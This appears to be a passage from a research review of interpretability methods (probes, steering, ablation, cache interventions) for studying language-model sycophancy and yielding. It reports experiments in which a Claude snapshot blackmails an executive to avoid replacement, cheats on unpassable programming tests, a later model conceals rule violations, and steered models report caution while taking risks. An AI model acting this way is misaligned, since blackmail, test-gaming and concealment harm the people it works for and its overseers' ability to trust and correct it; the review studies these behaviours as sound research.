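*Before the Choice* gives an example of a probe that could succeed for the wrong reason. The model chose a path in a puzzle, and the probe had to identify which of the unchosen paths continued further. In one version, the probe could find this target by elimination once it had identified the chosen path. A corrected version used pairs of puzzles with the same choice and the same candidate activations but different targets. A probe that relied only on the choice and those activations would give the same answer to both puzzles, so it could be right at most half the time.

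In the corrected version, the probe's accuracy was 0.521, not significantly above 0.5 (*p* = 0.18). The probe had passed tests on information known to be present, which makes this failure more informative than most, but the information could still be at another token or in a form that this probe can't detect. Likewise, if a probe finds no trace of a model's original answer after the model has yielded, the answer could still be at another token or in a form that the probe can't detect.

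### Two directions for moral judgement

A double dissociation between two directions might seem to overcome some of these limits. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to judge whether actions were acceptable. Some questions appealed to a rule and others to the consequences, and both kinds had a balanced mix of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Shi trained one probe to recognize the kind of question and another to recognize the correct verdict.

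The first probe's readings correlated at 0.88 to 0.98 with the kind of question and at most 0.03 with the verdict. The second probe's readings correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the verdict and below 0.06 with the kind of question. The models therefore encode the two properties separately, not on a single scale from lenient to strict.

Much of this pattern follows from the balanced dataset. When two properties are uncorrelated, a reading that correlates at 0.90 with one can correlate at no more than √(1 − 0.90²), or 0.44, with the other. A probe trained to identify the kind of question also gains no accuracy from using the verdict. Any two balanced properties that a linear probe can read well would probably produce a similar result.

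Shi found almost no selective effect from removing the directions. For a parallel with Broca's and Wernicke's patients, removing one direction would have to make a model insensitive to rules or consequences, and removing the other would have to impair its verdicts. Adding the first direction did change the models' verdicts, so it can influence behaviour, but the models don't seem to depend on it.

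On neutral prompts, the reading along the first direction also did not predict whether a model would reason from rules or from consequences (*r* = −0.056, *p* = 0.79). These values imply a sample of only about 25 prompts, so a moderate correlation, positive or negative, remains possible.

The direction may largely reflect wording. On 32 questions with new phrasing, the probe identified the kind of question 19 times, a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A simple keyword detector got 24 right. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how a moral question is framed, not that they have two styles of moral reasoning.

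### When a direction changes its meaning

Researchers train most probes on isolated statements, but a model gives in during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation can reverse a probe's readings. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score from the factual answer's. The sum of these differences, the *margin*, is positive when the probe scores the factual answers higher overall and negative when it scores the false ones higher.

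Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and added a few examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative even for basic science questions. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it would have to track the truth in both.

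The new probe's readings also reversed during longer conversations, but only on questions related to the topic. After a conversation about the model's consciousness, the probe scored the answer that the model has subjective experiences as more factual than the answer that it doesn't, while readings for unrelated science questions stayed roughly the same. The effect was similar whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had inserted a script from another model. A text presented explicitly as science fiction had a much weaker effect. When the script had two language models argue for and against being conscious, the readings swung back and forth.

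Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations may follow the role the conversation implies. The model's encoding of the facts may change, or the direction may come to represent something closer to "what this character would assert". The probe can't distinguish these possibilities.

Either would complicate a study of yielding. Suppose a user insists on a wrong answer for five turns, the model agrees, and a truth probe then scores the wrong answer higher than the correct one. The model's words and activations would match, but it would be unclear whether the model had lost the correct answer or the probe had stopped measuring truth. Testing the probe on unrelated facts at the same point in the conversation would show whether it had failed altogether. But as the consciousness conversation shows, those readings could stay normal even if the probe's direction had changed its meaning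 for the disputed answer alone.

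## Changing internal states to see whether behaviour follows

A probe may detect a difference that does not affect the answer. To test whether it does, researchers change a model's activations while keeping its prompt and weights the same, and check whether the output changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. Adding a direction gives evidence of whether it is *sufficient* for a behaviour in a particular context. Removing it, or *ablation*, gives evidence of whether it is *necessary* on a particular set of inputs. If strengthening one direction makes a firm model yield, a difference in that direction's activation could explain why another model yields, but the cause could still be something else.

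### Emotion vectors and Claude's decisions

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of Alex, an AI assistant at a company. Alex learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model blackmailed Kyle. They used an earlier snapshot of the model because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed him. They also counted how often the model cheated on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass.

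They steered with the "desperate" and "calm" vectors at a strength of 0.05, meaning the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on one programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotion in general doesn't explain it. Strengthening "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it to bargain, so a lower blackmail rate can come with worse behaviour.

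Steering sometimes changed what the model did without changing its tone. In one programming transcript with "desperate" strengthened, the model cheated but its writing stayed composed. With "calm" weakened, it cheated while writing "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." In the blackmail scenario, strengthening "desperate" did make the model's reasoning frantic. The contrast in tone rests on a few example transcripts, but the change in cheating is well supported. Across seven programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of "desperate" went from −0.1 to 0.1.

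Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors influence behaviour without steering. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and measured how active each emotion vector was for each activity. They then steered with 35 of the vectors. The more closely a vector's activation had tracked the unsteered model's preferences, the more those preferences shifted under steering with that vector (*r* = 0.85). This is better evidence than a steering effect alone, because activations in the unsteered model predicted the steering results. However, the steering strength was 0.5, ten times that in the table.

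*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the "desperate" vector may represent a type of situation that people describe in emotional language, such as an agent running out of options, rather than an emotion. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, strengthening it should have made the text visibly desperate, but an internal state can affect a decision without affecting the wording. The alternative is still plausible, because the stories used to find the vector probably contain many characters who are running out of options. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the stories' settings may partly confound their vectors.

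Peiris proposes measuring emotion vectors in episodes where a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, concealed rule violations. Anthropic reported sparse autoencoder features for these episodes but no emotion vector readings. If the emotion vectors were flat while features for concealment were active, monitoring emotions would miss an important part of the model's state.

### Sharing a geometry but not a state

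The steering experiment closest to the contrast between Qwen and Llama concerns sycophancy. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. By default, the model politely suggests coincidence. When steered towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it encourages the user to see the paintings as a gift. At −0.1, it rejects the belief more bluntly.

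Two copies of Claude steered this way would behave in opposite ways despite having the same weights. They would also have the same emotion geometry at the first layer where researchers add the vector, because steering shifts every emotion's representation there by the same amount in the same direction. In the toy model, such a constant shift reversed answers without changing the RDM, and these results suggest that it can change sycophancy in a real model.

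Training may produce similar shifts. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion probes to Claude's base and post-trained versions, just before each began its reply. Post-training increased the readings for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and reduced those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When a user called the model "basically perfect", the base version said it was flattered, while the post-trained version said the praise made it uncomfortable. The changes on neutral and emotionally challenging prompts correlated at 0.90, so much of the effect was a general shift across both kinds of prompt. The comparison assumes that each probe measures the same concept in both versions, and it doesn't test whether the shift caused the blunter reply.

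Two sets of vectors can also arrange emotions in much the same way while pointing in different directions. In Claude, the vectors for the current speaker's emotions are nearly at right angles to those for the other person's emotions, yet the two sets have similar geometry. Vectors from third-person stories, like those Jeong used, lie closer to the vectors for the current speaker. We may therefore learn little from Jeong's comparison about how Qwen and Llama encode a user's anger while they are writing a reply.

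Models could also differ in how strongly they act on the same concept. In the earlier extraction paper, Jeong used the vectors to steer nine small models, including Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. According to an independent classifier, the emotional tone shifted in the expected direction in 37 of 40 cases. The vectors can therefore influence what small models write, but tone is much easier to change than a decision to keep or drop an answer. Jeong did not test how the steered models respond to a user's objections.

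At similar steering strengths, the reading for "hostile" rose by 563 in Qwen's instruct version and by only 22 in Llama's. These rises can't be compared directly as measures of responsiveness, because Jeong scales the added vector to the size of the model's activations. Larger activations therefore produce a larger rise even if the text changes no more. Both models broke down under strong steering. When the strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is, increased by factors of 24 and 44, and Qwen began to insert Chinese words. Comparing how strongly two models act on hostility would require a range of strengths at which both still write normally.

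van der Ben and colleagues found similar main emotion directions in Apertus and Gemma but leave steering along them to future work. It is therefore unknown whether either model uses those directions, or whether they use them in the same way.

### What models report about themselves and what they do

A model's descriptions of its own tendencies can be a misleading substitute for measuring them. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruct models personality questionnaires and behavioural tests, including tests of risk-taking and sycophancy. Both models in Jeong's pair were among the 12. Only about 24% of the associations between a stated trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

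About 24% of the associations between self-reports and behaviour were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 5%, so some relationships are probably real but unlike those in people. In the persona experiments, which are a more direct test, telling a model to be agreeable greatly increased the agreeableness it reported but had a weak and inconsistent effect on whether it changed its answer to match a user's opinion.

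A questionnaire and a behavioural test use different prompts, which may put the model in different internal states. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore added the same vector at the same strength during both. They studied Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B.

The models played two games. In one, they chose how many cards to turn over, with each card bringing a reward or a loss. In the other, they chose how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. The models also answered two self-report questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory, which covers personality in general, and DOSPERT, which asks about specific risky activities. The researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling replies.

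The researchers built directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups. The table shows each group's median effect as a multiple of the standard deviation for random directions. They counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 times that standard deviation.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a game, such as "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
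| The model's own cautious and risky choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with the directions from descriptions and profiles had effects above the threshold on self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and game, but on behaviour in none. The effects on behaviour did not pass the threshold even when the steering was up to eight times as strong.

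Only the game instructions affected both. To test whether the instructions did this by changing a general attitude to risk, Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 "shortcut" directions, which represent things like task wording, answer format and large quantities. After the removal, the instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), while the directions from the model's own choices kept 74%. Much of the instructions' effect therefore seems to come from cues such as "as many as possible". However, taking more risk in these games means choosing a larger number, so removing quantity cues may also remove part of the risky strategy.

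### Do self-report and behaviour have separate representations?

Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions affecting behaviour were nearly at right angles to those affecting self-report. Each direction kept 92% to 102% of its effect after they removed any overlap with the directions for the other output. They conclude that largely separate directions control behaviour and self-report.

The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it appears. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many different directions can have the same effect on a model's output, because many of the differences between them don't affect later layers. Suppose later layers use only the first of three coordinates. The directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) then have identical effects, although their cosine is only 0.1. Subtracting from (1, 3, 0) its projection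 onto (1, 0, 3) leaves (0.9, 3, −0.3), which keeps 90% of the effect. Two directions can therefore pass both tests and still change the output through the same component.

The selective effects are better evidence, because a direction that changes questionnaire answers but not card choices can't contain much of whatever controls the card choices. But the study also found that directions from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. The models therefore don't seem to have a general disposition towards risk that controls their behaviour but is missing from their self-reports. Their choices in each game may depend largely on something specific to that game.

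The evidence about later processing is less clear. Kocielnik and colleagues also removed the other groups' directions from the activations at every layer, not just from the added vector. This reduced the retained effect to 40–61% for behaviour and 32–38% for self-report. Directions that barely overlap where researchers add them can therefore still depend on some of the same later computation.

However, these figures come from removing directions that affect the same output. They show shared processing among different ways of changing behaviour, or among different ways of changing self-report, but not between behaviour and self-report. The removal may also interfere with answering in general. When the researchers removed the 12 shortcut directions from the activations during the questionnaires, steering lost its effect, but the models' unsteered answers changed too.

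The final experiment combined one direction for behaviour, *B*, with one for self-report, *S*:

*v* = normalize[(1 − β)*B* + *s*β*S*].

Here β sets the share given to self-report, and *s* is 1 to push both outputs in the same direction or −1 to push them in opposite directions. With *s* = 1, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. With *s* = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89%, depending on the model). Kocielnik and colleagues could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

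This result largely follows from the earlier one, since combining two directions with separate effects should produce both effects. The percentages also reflect only the direction of each change, not its size. The more interesting result is that *B* sometimes pushed self-report in the same direction as behaviour. Where it did so more strongly, the two were harder to move in opposite directions. Self-report and behaviour are therefore weakly linked, most noticeably in Ministral.

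The study gives researchers who compare models with opposite behaviour a reason to measure flip rates rather than substitute questionnaires. It also suggests that yielding on opinions and yielding on facts may need separate steering tests, as Baez and colleagues' probes had already indicated for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Replacing cached attention states

Steering usually adds one fixed vector, while another method replaces part of what a model has stored about the conversation so far. For every token, each attention layer computes a *key*, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to it, and a *value*, which is the information they receive. The model keeps both in a cache, so changing the cache affects every token that follows.

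In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this method to switch Llama 3.1 8B between two characters. The prompt described Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency nurse, but the researchers replaced some of the cached states with states from a run in which the model played Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding bootcamp. The user asked why their sourdough starter had died. For each set of layers, they generated ten replies and counted words and phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no".

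| Layers replaced | Alignment with Priya in those layers | Shift towards Priya at layer 28 | Priya phrases per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.91 | −1.38 | 0.3 |
| 9–20 | 0.89 | 3.83 | 15.5 |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | 4.09 | 10.5 |
| All | 0.87 to 0.94 | 3.96 | 24.8 |

Priya's style carried over with the text largely intact only when the researchers replaced the middle layers. The proportion of distinct words in those replies was 0.77, about the same as in an ordinary Priya reply. It fell to 0.65 when they replaced all layers and to 0.39 when they replaced the late layers, because the model began to repeat itself.

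The high alignment scores result from how the score is calculated, so they are not a discovery about the model. Each score is the inserted values' cosine similarity to Priya's cached values minus their similarity to the nurse's. The inserted values are Priya's own, so the first similarity is exactly 1, and a score of 0.91 means only that the two characters' original values had a similarity of 0.09. Replacing the early layers' values did not move layer 28's values towards Priya's, so the early layers also don't provide a case of matching representations with different behaviour.

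Layer 28 is a better comparison. Replacing the middle layers, the late layers or all of them shifted layer 28 by similar amounts, but the quality of the text varied greatly. Two runs can therefore look equally Priya-like on one internal measure but produce very different replies.

Priya's cached states also contain traces of the words she had already written. In a control experiment, Sun, Lu and colleagues compared the two characters on the same sequence of tokens. The shift at layer 28 persisted for the middle layers (3.60), so her earlier words can't fully explain it. But the contrast in style was weaker. The middle and late layers produced similar numbers of Priya phrases (10.7 and 9.2 per 100 words), and the proportion of distinct words for the middle layers fell to 0.60.

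Many of the phrases are hesitations, so broken text can count as more like Priya. The study also used one model, one question and a pair of characters chosen because their representations were far apart. It supports the narrower point that it matters which layers researchers intervene on. This is also relevant to comparing Qwen and Llama at different depths.

### Effects the model would not produce on its own

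An intervention can give the expected result through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an internal state has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the user is angry and −1 when the user is calm, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but if it were positive, later layers would make the model apologize. The user's mood therefore has no effect on the model's behaviour.

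The direction (1, 1) distinguishes angry from calm states perfectly. Suppose a researcher copies the component along it from an angry state, (1, 0), into a calm one, (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The model apologizes, but only because the edit changed the second coordinate, which never changes in normal use. Copying the whole state would have revealed the problem, because replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) has no effect on the output.

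*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses this problem, which it traces to work by Makelov and colleagues in 2024. Keeping the edit small doesn't rule the problem out. In the example, the edit has a length of about 1.4, which is shorter than the natural difference of 2 between the two states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions push activations outside their normal range. This can be harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also trigger dormant behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the distance from normal activations doesn't show which of these has happened, and that in a real network we have no independent record of the true mechanism to check against.

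Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under realistic assumptions, almost no steered state could be produced exactly by any prompt. There are only countably many prompts, while activations can vary continuously, so prompts cannot produce nearly all of the possible states. This would matter little if the unreachable states were extremely close to reachable ones. But when they searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three models, the closest activations they found were still far away. A vector that makes a firm model yield may therefore put it in a state that no argument from a user could produce.

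Steering vectors can also be unreliable. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites evidence that they often stop working when prompts change, and that results vary between models and methods. Braun found that steering works better when the individual examples used to build a vector differ in a consistent direction. Researchers can check this before they steer, which would help them tell whether a model resists a concept or their vector is poor.

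Even a vector that reliably controls a model's behaviour may not be something the model itself uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that claiming the model uses a direction requires more evidence, such as showing that the direction works in new settings and affects only the intended concept. Ablation, which removes a direction from the model's activations, can help test such a claim. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used eight emotion directions to classify tweets as positive or negative from the activations of two Qwen 2.5 models, with accuracies of 89% and 91%. Removing those directions reduced the models' own accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions did. On a second dataset, the extra losses were about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. The models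 therefore seem to rely on these directions only slightly, or to have other ways of reaching the same answer.

Subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced Claude's blackmail rate from 22% to 0%, which suggests that the vector's ordinary activation contributes to the blackmail. But subtracting a fixed vector can push the activation below zero and make the model unusually calm. Ablation, which sets the component along "desperate" to zero, would test more directly whether the blackmail depends on it.
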